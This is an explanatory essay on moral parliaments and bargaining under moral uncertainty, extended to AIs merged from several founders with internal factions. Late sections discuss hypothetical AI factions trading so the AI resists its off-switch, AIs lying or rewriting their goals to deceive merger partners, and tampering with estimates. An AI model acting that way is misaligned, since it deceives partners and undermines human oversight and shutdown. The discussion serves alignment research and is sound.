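# Moral parliaments and internal bargaining in agents that combine several value systems

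## What is a moral parliament, and how could it describe an AI?

A moral parliament is a model for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. Each theory that the decision-maker finds at all plausible has delegates in an imaginary assembly, and more plausible theories have more delegates. The delegates negotiate and vote on what the decision-maker does. Philosophers devised the model for individual people, but it can also describe an AI that several earlier AIs have built to serve all their goals at once, with each set of goals as a party in the assembly.

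MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem that the model addresses with the case of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal, or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. Suppose she is torn between a partial view, on which her own life and projects count for extra and the meal is slightly better, and an impartial view, on which everyone's welfare counts the same and the nets are far better. More research on malaria won't help her, because she is uncertain about which moral theory is correct, not about the facts. This is called moral uncertainty. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives it, say 60% for the partial view and 40% for the impartial one.

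The simplest rule is to follow one's favourite theory, meaning the one with the highest credence, and under it Alice goes out to dinner. This rule ignores how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes an agent with 51% credence that one option is slightly better and 49% credence that it is enormously worse. The rule still picks that option. Its recommendation also depends, absurdly, on how one counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided evenly among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite, at 10% against 9% for each version of utilitarianism, so the rule follows egoism even where all ten versions forbid what it recommends.

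Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) fixes both faults. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Under MEC, Alice takes the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by her credence in each theory. If the meal scores 10 and the nets 8 on the partial view, and the meal scores 0 and the nets 100 on the impartial one, the meal averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the nets average 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 100 = 44.8, so Alice buys the nets.

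But the impartial view doesn't determine that figure of 100. It ranks the nets above the meal, and with more options it could make one gap three times as large as another, but it doesn't specify how its points convert into the partial view's. If the nets score 1 instead of 100, every judgement within the impartial view stays the same, but the average for the nets drops to 5.2 and Alice goes back to choosing the meal. So the first objection to MEC is that theories may share no common scale.

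The second problem is that a theory with huge stakes can dominate a decision even at a tiny credence. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose the theories' scales do match, and someone gives this one a credence of one in ten thousand. A summer of driving that kills twenty thousand insects then weighs as much as two human deaths, and this person has to plan much of their life around a theory they are nearly certain is false.

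Despite these two complaints, MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of MEC as the default, and its supporters have looked for rules that would put theories on an equal footing, such as giving every theory's scores the same variance. Still, the complaints are a large part of why a different kind of answer is attractive.

### Bostrom's proposal

According to Newberry and Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) made the idea public on 1 January 2009 in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, which starts from the problem of scale. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive, might raise the total by 5 units and lower the average by 2. Although both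 theories rank outcomes by happiness, there is no obvious way to compare the gain of 5 in the total with the loss of 2 in the average.

Bostrom suggested having imaginary delegates bargain instead of looking for the exchange rate. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and one should do what they decide. Alice's parliament would have 60 delegates for the partial view and 40 for the impartial one. If the £20 were the only issue, the 60 could outvote the 40. But suppose Alice also has to decide how to use a £2,000 legacy. The impartial delegates, who care a hundred times as much about the larger sum, could offer to vote for restaurant dinners all year in return for the legacy, and the partial delegates might well accept. In Bostrom's own example, someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total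 utilitarianism. Their parliament might lead them to donate some of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly.

The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a rule now known as proportional chances voting. Under this rule, even a majority could lose to a minority, so it has a reason to bargain. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

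Both complaints against MEC are much weaker when applied to a moral parliament. Delegates need only compare issues by the standards of their own theory, so nobody has to convert one theory's points into another's. And the delegates of the insect theory, who hold one seat in ten thousand, can't gain more seats by insisting that every issue is a catastrophe. They can use what little influence they have on the issue they care about most, but then they have none left for other issues.

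Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor", doubted that it was literally and exactly correct, and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". The opening post of a 2014 forum discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces a follow-up comment in which he listed some of the gaps. He and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. They wanted to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but had not worked out exactly what that would exclude. Twelve years after Bostrom's blog post, Newberry and Ord still presented the parliament as a family of possible solutions, one for each choice of voting method and procedure. Others have since dropped the voting and kept the bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, which is standard in economics. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in a paper forthcoming in *Ergo*, use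 a method meant to justify splitting one's donations among charities in proportion to one's credences.

### Factions in a merged AI

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe moral uncertainty as a conflict between internal parts of an agent that can act only as a whole. This is a metaphor when applied to a person, but it might be almost literally true of some AIs.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. They can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because neither side knows what the other knows. Merging creates a lasting problem for companies, since their managers and staff have interests of their own. AIs might avoid that problem by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own goals and handing it everything they have.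 The original AIs would have to check the new AI's goal only once, during construction. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily in this way until only one was left. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that the ability to merge would probably help make an AI competitive. In that case, an AI that humans can shut down or alter might be at a disadvantage, because others would be unable to merge with it.

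A cake example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) can illustrate a weighted average of goals. Two people own a robot that will either divide a cake between them or give one of them all of it. Each owner's satisfaction is 0 with no cake, 20 with half and 30 with the whole cake. An assignment of numbers like this is called a utility function. Higher numbers mark outcomes the agent prefers, and the gaps between the numbers determine which gambles the agent would accept. The second half of the cake adds only 10, so either owner would choose a certain half, worth 20, over a coin toss for the whole cake, worth 15 on average.

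Suppose the owners had planned on that coin toss. Splitting the cake instead raises both of them from 15 to 20. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. After the split, no Pareto improvement is left, since giving the whole cake to one owner would add 10 for that owner and take 20 from the other. The split is therefore Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine who gets what, so unfortunately giving everything to the first owner is also Pareto optimal, because any cake for the second would have to come from the first.

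The robot can multiply each owner's utility by a weight, add the results and choose the option with the largest sum, so the weights determine who gets the cake. With weights of one half each, the even split scores 20 and giving the whole cake to either owner scores 15. If the first owner's weight rises to 0.7, giving that owner the whole cake scores 21 and the split still scores 20, so the second owner gets nothing. The choice switches at a weight of two thirds. A merged agent that runs on a single sum of this kind has a compromise utility function, and its founders would do all their bargaining over the weights, before it exists. Critch and Russell cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi that gives a reasonable argument for this design. If the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of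 their utilities.

On that design, nothing like a parliament remains after the deal. But Dai soon saw a problem with it. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described two AIs with all-or-nothing goals that cannot both succeed. An AI maximising the sum of the two would put everything into whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, and the founder with the other goal, foreseeing this, would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AIs may need to represent the beliefs and interests of groups, and that the standard theory of rational choice, which was made for individuals, is inadequate for this. One way to represent a group is to keep its members distinct inside the agent, with each founder's goals forming a faction that has some influence over the agent's decisions. People disagree about whether merged agents would keep these factions or combine their goals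 into a single scale of value.

The evidence on this is theoretical. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and examine when a composite agent can leave every member strictly better off by that member's own standard. A plain average of the members' distributions can never do this, but averaging the logarithms of their probabilities can, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. This gives some support to the idea that an agent's parts could all gain by belonging to it, though it leaves open whether they would go on agreeing.

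### Where the two uses come apart

Bostrom, and later Newberry and Ord, wrote about how a single decision-maker should deliberate. Applying their results to merged AIs is an inference that could fail at several points.

One difference is how seats are allocated. In Alice's parliament they follow her credences, which ought to follow the arguments. In a merged AI, a faction's share would depend on what its founder could bring to the merger or withhold from it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* says that compromise bargains are weighted by power, and that "might makes right". An AI with most of the computers would get most of the weight, however repugnant its goals. The merged case is easier in one respect, because the founders only need an exchange rate between their utility functions that they can all accept. If one founder multiplies its utility function by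 ten, the others can insist on dividing its weight by ten, which leaves the result unchanged. Alice, if she uses MEC, seems to need the correct exchange rate.

Bostrom's device works only while the delegates believe that an option's share of the votes is its chance of winning, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through this deception, at least over time, but reply that imaginary delegates are as ignorant as we stipulate. That is a fair reply for a thought experiment, but the factions of a merged AI would be working parts of a capable system, perhaps with access to its code and certainly to its record of past decisions. If they noticed that the largest bloc had won every vote, a faction with 51% of the votes would have little reason to offer concessions.

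The weights also change for different reasons. If Alice reads a good argument for impartiality, her credence shifts and some seats change hands, as they should. Context may matter too. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) point out that consequentialist theories presuppose an ability to foresee the effects of one's actions, which an agent in the real world often lacks. Once they allow for such factors, an AI agent that combines several moral theories can violate the seemingly commonsense weak Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another whenever every theory does. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when one pools the groups.

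In a merged agent the weights come from a deal, and no faction has any reason to accept a smaller weight because it has lost an argument about ethics. But a faction could still lose weight if its factual predictions turn out to be wrong. Critch and Russell prove that when the founders start with different beliefs, fixed weights are no longer generally Pareto optimal. In effect, the founders do better by betting, with each accepting less influence if its own predictions fail in return for more if they come true. Suppose two people own a cake that a robot will divide, and one is 90% sure that the cake will be red while the other is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a certain half of the cake at 20, and values a deal that gives the whole cake to whoever is right at 27. Both therefore prefer the deal, although whoever is wrong will regret it once the robot has seen the cake.

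The last difference, and perhaps the most serious, is the role of threats. Alice's delegates exist only in her deliberation, so nothing would happen to them if they failed to agree. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, the bargaining is only metaphorical, and the modeller has to choose what counts as disagreement. Bostrom can forbid blackmail by stipulation, though a participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* mentions the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that a delegate might threaten to vote against something important to make others offer concessions. The founders of a merged AI would have had real alternatives to agreement, including war, and the terms of the merger would reflect how much damage each could do. Whether their factions could keep making threats afterwards depends on what each still controls, which nobody can settle by stipulation.

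Another participant in the same discussion came close to combining the two uses. They described an AI whose values are a collection of value systems under something like a voting procedure, and which is about to build a more powerful successor. If three factions hold 40, 35 and 25% of the votes, the first two can vote for a successor that serves only them, excluding the third even though it may have made concessions for years. The participant had worked on this problem at two workshops in Boston. None of the voting systems they tried reliably prevented it, and a special rule for successors would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which they thought would be hard to write.

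The third faction would have needed a stable settlement, meaning an agreement that no group of factions able to change it would gain by changing. If the founders expected such a settlement, they could merge and stop bargaining. Otherwise, they would have to expect that any important decision, or any news that shifted the odds, might lead the factions to renegotiate the terms of the merger. The question about a merged agent is therefore whether its factions reach a stable settlement or keep renegotiating.

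## Would an AI built from several agents keep separate factions?

Factions can reopen a bargain only if they survive the merger, and there is a good argument that they would not. Harsanyi's theorem shows that if the founders share the same beliefs, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The founders might as well then agree on the weights and build an AI whose single goal is to maximise that sum.

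### Harsanyi's theorem and the jointly built successor

The theorem can be shown on a graph for an AI with two founders. Each policy the AI could follow is a point, with the first founder's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Critch and Russell assume that the AI can also pick one of several policies at random at the outset and then stick to it. A fair coin toss between two policies gives the point halfway between them, so the achievable points fill a shape with no dents or holes. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right-hand edge, where neither founder can gain unless the other loses. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of it. The slope of the line gives the weights, because every point on the line has the same weighted sum of utilities and no point in the shape has a higher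 one.

The two owners in the earlier example each get 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one, which gives the corner points (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). The even split is a sharp corner, so the ruler can rest against it at any slope that gives the first owner a weight between one third and two thirds.

The founders will disagree about which point on the edge to choose, but neither has any reason to accept a point inside the shape when both could do better. The point they choose corresponds to a set of weights that they can write into an AI. This argument holds only if the founders have the same beliefs, as the bet on the cake's colour showed.

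Dai's original proposal explains why AIs might be able to do this. An AI cannot easily prove what code it is running, but two AIs that build a third can watch it being made. In a version that Dai credits to Tim Freeman, another contributor to the same mailing list, both AIs monitor the construction of a successor that runs the agreed code, then hand over their resources and shut down. Dai also suggested that minds that cannot merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the common utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. That process might stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left.

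But Harsanyi's theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that the founders would get rid of the factions. A parliament of factions whose decisions were Pareto optimal would also act as if it maximised a weighted sum. Still, on the theorem's assumptions, the founders would gain nothing by keeping the factions, and running a parliament would presumably use some resources.

### Linear goals and the coin toss

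The weighted sum can give one founder everything when the founders' goals don't blend. Richard Ngo, who wrote the 2025 paper on composite agents with Lee and Kondor, illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who value cake linearly, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If there are ten cakes and the AI puts a weight of 0.51 on Alice's utility and 0.49 on Bob's, each cake adds 0.51 to the total if Alice gets it and 0.49 if Bob does, so Alice gets all ten. If the weights are reversed, Bob gets them all. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the AI has no reason to prefer an even split to any other, and it would give everything to Bob if Alice's cakes were very slightly harder to deliver.

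On the graph, the edge is now a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and a ruler laid against its middle touches the whole line. The theorem still holds, because the even split maximises a weighted sum. But every other division on the line maximises the same sum, so maximising it gives the AI no reason to choose the even split over the others.

Dai's example of two AIs with incompatible goals is a harder case. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. A fair division doesn't help, because with 50% each, both get a utility of 0.

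The usual solution is a single coin toss, with odds that the founders bargain over. They then create an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. Alice and Bob would each expect five cakes. Dai thought that an AI should insist on a chance close to 50%, but that seems right only for evenly matched founders. If the paperclip AI expects a 30% chance of winning a war and the staple AI a 50% chance, with a 20% chance that the war ruins both, then a toss that gives them chances of 40% and 60% leaves each ten percentage points better off than war would.

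Two founders who prefer the toss to either of its results are not, as a pair, a utility maximiser, because a utility maximiser values a gamble at the average value of its results and so can't prefer the gamble to both of them. The AI they end up with, however, is a utility maximiser. It has no factions and does nothing for the founder who lost the toss.

Ngo objects that whoever loses the toss will have a strong incentive to renege. Both founders knew the odds and gained in expectation, which explains why they would sign the deal but doesn't hold the loser to it afterward. Under Dai and Freeman's procedure, however, the founders could hand over everything before the coin lands, leaving nobody to renege. Ngo's objection still applies if a founder controls something after the toss, such as its own hardware or a part of the new AI.

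The founders may not need a coin if the AI can sometimes make more cake for one of them than for the other with the same resources. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In the first, the AI's resources will make 12 cakes for Alice or 8 for Bob, and in the second, 8 for Alice or 12 for Bob. If each founder always controls half the resources, each gets 6 cakes in one situation and 4 in the other, an average of 5. An AI that weights them equally gives everything to whichever founder it can make more cakes for, so each gets 12 cakes half the time, an average of 6. Founders with linear goals should prefer this. Ngo accepts the point but thinks the approach fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. An AI that is close to indifferent will move all the cake in response to a small change in how many cakes it expects to make for each founder, and a founder who could tamper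 with those estimates would have a strong reason to do so.

Ngo prefers procedures in which each party does best by acting honestly, such as dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Alice and Bob would then each get half of whatever cake there was, and neither would have a reason to renege. In the example above, each would give up one cake in six on average, which is roughly what they lose by staying separate.

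The linear case matters less if the founders' goals have diminishing returns, or cover many things that the founders value differently. The edge of the graph is then curved, and a weighted sum will share things out without a coin toss. Tossing for control would be wasteful, as it was for the two owners of the robot. But an AI that values every extra paperclip equally is a standard example in this field, and the founders can't count on their goals avoiding the linear case.

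### Ngo's case for lasting factions

All of this assumes that the founders can build whatever AI they agree on, and can tell that they have built it. Ngo is more interested in founders who can't, and compares them to a married couple. If the partners divide the decisions, they will sometimes make conflicting choices because they haven't had a chance to talk. It would be more efficient for one partner to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to that, because a spouse with all the power no longer has to care what the other one wants. So each keeps some power, and they accept the inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for a similar reason.

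Verification would be particularly hard for AIs that are neural networks, as today's leading models are. Joint construction works well if each founder's code contains an explicit utility function, because the founders can read both functions and add them. A neural network contains billions of numbers and no line of code that states its goals. Engineers already merge networks by combining these numbers, but there is little reason to expect the merged network to pursue an agreed mixture of the founders' goals.

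Lee and colleagues offer a more principled way to add networks together. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the words that actually come next, so Lee and colleagues treat the logarithm of the probability as its implicit utility. Taking a weighted sum of several networks' scores then amounts to taking a weighted sum of their utilities. But this utility only covers the choice of next words, and a founder that wanted paperclips would still need to know how the combined network would act on that goal.

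Another of their theorems counts against merging, because it shows that for certain groups of members, no set of positive weights leaves everyone better off. They had also ruled out the plain average of the members' probabilities, which they describe as a random dictatorship, and that is the same as the coin toss. However, their standard is strict, because each member compares the result with getting its own way entirely, whereas founders who might otherwise go to war would compare it with the war.

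A founder might also lie. Ngo imagines one who demands extra cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. If the other side insists on inspecting its code, the liar could first rewrite itself so that the claim becomes true. Dai has answered that the merger could use each side's real goals, worked out from historical records such as how each AI was trained, and that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at them. Ngo doubts this, because AIs that are better at detecting deception will tend to face AIs that are better at deceiving. Two AIs might also find a way to reveal their inner workings only if both do so, which would benefit both. The disagreement between Ngo and Dai is probably the most important in this section, though it concerns technology that nobody has built.

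*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) gives another reason to expect factions, which applies even to an AI with a single founder. An agent's goals depend on its concepts, and its concepts change as it learns. For example, if a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven stops believing in souls, he must either drop the goal or find a reasonable substitute, such as avoiding torture in this life. Ngo suggests treating goals as subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with a further goal of making the whole system simpler and more consistent. A fairly stupid subagent could keep a lot of influence over a clever agent if it had secured that influence early. An AI with one simple goal is then a limiting case in which the goal of consistency has all the bargaining power. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and it depends on strong assumptions. The subagents would have to know enough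 about their own situation to defend themselves, and their promises would have to bind later versions of the agent without anyone to enforce them.

The founders also can't foresee every decision their AI will face. A weighted sum of utilities commits them to an answer in every case, including ones they would have wanted to discuss. Ngo therefore expects them to bargain over how the AI will make decisions. The AI might use an internal prediction market to form its beliefs, auction control over its actions to the subagents, and have them vote on what to value. For the vote, Ngo favours the random-ballot rule that Newberry and Ord proposed for the moral parliament.

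### Garrabrant's couple

This was partly inspired by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents. He rejects the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for being a utility maximiser. Under the axiom, if you prefer Boston to Atlanta, you should also prefer "California if possible, otherwise Boston" to "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta", as long as the chance of California is the same in both.

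Garrabrant describes a married couple who violate it. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would go to Boston. Then he learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would love to move there, and she likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because he gains so much if he gets it that it seems fair for her to have her choice if he doesn't.

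For example, suppose the wife values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 2 each, while the husband values Atlanta at 2, Boston at 4 and California at 10. Each would get zero if they separated. Suppose also that they choose the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities, which is the Nash bargaining solution. Without California, Atlanta scores 3 × 2 = 6 and Boston scores 2 × 4 = 8, so they choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives her 2.2 and him 8.4 on average, a product of about 18.5. Falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, a product of 17.6, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback. No fixed weighted sum of their utilities could produce this switch, because adding the same chance of California to both plans would leave their order unchanged.

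Nobody could exploit the couple by waiting until the job fell through and then charging them a penny to go to Boston after all. They would refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a whole plan and are sticking to it. A sceptic can say that the husband still wants to live in Boston and that only his promise is stopping him. If he could pay his wife to move there, they might both do better, though Garrabrant assumes that nothing he could offer would efficiently make up for a decision this big.

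Garrabrant's example challenges Harsanyi's theorem less than it seems to. Each of the couple's choices, taken separately, maximises a weighted sum. The wife's weight is below two thirds when they choose Boston and above two thirds when they choose Atlanta as the fallback. Founders who could list every future decision in one plan would therefore need only one set of weights. Otherwise, they are in the couple's position whenever a new option turns up, and fixed weights would prevent their AI from compensating one founder for what another had gained elsewhere. So Garrabrant's argument mostly supports Ngo's, and both depend on how much the founders can foresee.

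However, factions that cooperate well enough may stop being factions in any useful sense. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but they depend on one another so much that the colony looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. An agent can also be competent without factions, as a basic chess program is with one fixed way of scoring positions. Ngo responds that chess is an unusually tidy domain. In messier domains, an agent may need a part that can object to a clever plan because similar plans usually fail, even if that part can't find a flaw in the plan's reasoning.

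### Would factions sign away their vetoes?

Suppose the founders do build an AI with separate factions, each of which can veto any change it dislikes. John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, once thought such an arrangement could last. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that chooses pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs both their votes, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it prefers neither pizza to the other but is not indifferent between them, since an indifferent committee would swap for a small bribe. Nobody can trick it into paying for a series of swaps that leaves it with the pizza it started with. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options as long as they contain no cycles,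 and suggested that financial markets and human minds work roughly like this.

The researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that a committee that can't be tricked into losing might still pass up a sure gain. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) gives the example of a system that won't trade a mushroom for a pepper and won't trade a pepper for two mushrooms, even though making both trades would leave it with an extra mushroom. Factions that notice this have a reason to make a deal, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such deals would turn the factions into a single utility maximiser.

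Their example has two factions, John and David, with these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rate mushroom equal to anchovy and anchovy equal to pepperoni. That would make mushroom equal to pepperoni, but they both prefer pepperoni.

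Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David on average. Each gives way in one situation, and the contract replaces the chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni.

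The contract needs adjusting if one situation is more common than the other. Suppose the second arises 75% of the time. Giving up both vetoes would then lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose his anchovy too often. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third, decided once when they sign. They still end up with anchovy 75% of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other 25%. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

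The same kind of contract should work whenever both factions prefer one option to another and have no joint preference between either of these and some third option. Once no such set of three options is left, a single utility function describes what the factions do together. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that factions will keep signing contracts until they reach that point. They present this as a sketch and admit that it is odd for the factions to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That would make sense if a designer or training process had set the factions' preferences in advance.

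The philosopher Elliott Thornley targets this weakness, arguing that vetoing anything worse than the current pizza is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent could instead look ahead and avoid any plan that leaves it with something worse than it could have had, while choosing freely between options it can't compare. If it has mushroom and can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy. It gets the pepperoni without a contract and still has no general preference between pepperoni and anchovy. An agent that can't see ahead would miss the pepperoni, but it would never know, so it would be under no pressure to change.

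In the remaining case, where the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted, Thornley shows that completing the agent's preferences may not help either. Suppose an agent can't compare A with B, and picks A with probability *p*. Half the time, it loses the chance of an improved version of A if it picks A, and half the time it loses the chance of an improved B if it picks B. Its chance of missing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is, so the designer gains nothing by making it always choose A.

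*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports this reply with theorems. Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and chooses one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The gaps in its preferences don't gradually fill in as it makes more choices unless new options appear, and even then they fill in only up to a limit that depends on how many of the options the agent can't compare with one another. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

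So Wentworth and Lorell have not shown that an agent with incomplete preferences must become a utility maximiser. It is less clear that factions would therefore stay separate. Thornley and Petersen are writing about an agent that lacks a preference, whereas a faction has firm preferences and would seek a deal with the others. If the factions plan ahead together and choose a plan that none of them can improve on except at another's expense, the ruler argument applies again, and their plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Within that plan, it would be hard to distinguish them from a single utility maximiser. Their differences would show again when the AI met an option that the plan hadn't covered.

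Thornley is interested in this question because of AI safety. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post after Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build an AI that lets people switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) continues this research. It is about how to build an AI that never tries to block or cause its own shutdown but otherwise does its work. The paper's approach requires the AI's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences. A contract between factions could remove that independence. If one faction cares only about what happens when the off-switch is pressed, and the other only about what happens when it isn't, both could gain by having the AI press the switch in some situations and keep people from pressing it in others. Designers who want to keep an AI's preferences incomplete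 would therefore have to stop its factions from trading.

A more practical objection to Wentworth and Lorell is that contracts take time and effort to make, and private information can prevent them even when they don't. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private knowledge of what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy will produce every worthwhile trade. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price. The pizza contract requires less information than most, because it depends only on how each faction ranks the pizzas and how often each offer comes up. But John could still pretend to dislike a swap he would welcome, and ask for something in return for dropping his veto.

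These costs seem to matter in real markets. Wentworth and Lorell point out that most economists don't think a market behaves like a single agent, and they conclude that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the gains. It seems at least as likely that many of these contracts are missing because they would cost more than they are worth. Factions inside one AI would find contracts easier to arrange, since they would share much of their information and could perhaps inspect one another. They would probably sign contracts where a lot was at stake and keep their vetoes elsewhere.

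## Does voting by proportional chances lead factions to compromise?

Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting because it gives even the largest faction a reason to bargain. If factions have vetoes, the status quo stays in place whenever they disagree. Majority voting avoids this, but a faction with 51% of the votes never has to give anything up.

The procedure first gives each value system seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates then negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to vote together for a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion. Finally, a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so an option with 70 of 100 votes has a 70% chance.

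One way to run the lottery is to draw a ballot at random, which makes the rule look like "random dictator", under which a randomly chosen voter gets their own way. Newberry and Ord think this name is misleading because their delegates bargain before they vote, so the winning ballot may be for a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If all 100 delegates have agreed to vote for that compromise, it is certain to win.

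If the delegates haven't agreed on a compromise, the lottery can go badly. With 100 delegates, an option that 98 reject still wins one time in fifty. Newberry and Ord therefore keep Bostrom's idea that the delegates should believe a lottery decides the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This avoids the drawbacks of acting at random.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is divided among four moral views, which gives this parliament:

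| View | Delegates | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (only humans count) | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count, clams hardly do) | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare (pigs and clams both count) | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork (eating pork is always wrong) | 20 | Linguine or lentil curry |

If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. Sixty delegates strongly object to the pie and ten to the linguine, but none strongly object to the curry. The delegates believe that 40 votes for the pie mean a 40% chance of pie, so the other 60 have a good reason to bargain for those votes. Human Welfare's delegates should be willing to trade them for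 little in return, since only Kira's enjoyment of one meal is at stake for them.

This argument works only if the other delegates can offer Human Welfare something in return, such as votes on another motion. Curry is the worst dish by Human Welfare's standard, so no lottery over the three dishes could be worse for it than certain curry. If dinner is the only motion, linguine seems at least as likely as curry. Suppose the No Pork delegates would otherwise vote for curry, so that the votes split 40 for pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. If Human Welfare and No Pork both switch to linguine, its chance rises to 90% and the pie's falls to zero, which both No Pork and Vertebrate Welfare would prefer. On a scale where pie is worth 1 to Human Welfare and curry 0, Human Welfare also gains if linguine is worth more than two thirds. Only the ten Animal Welfare delegates would object.

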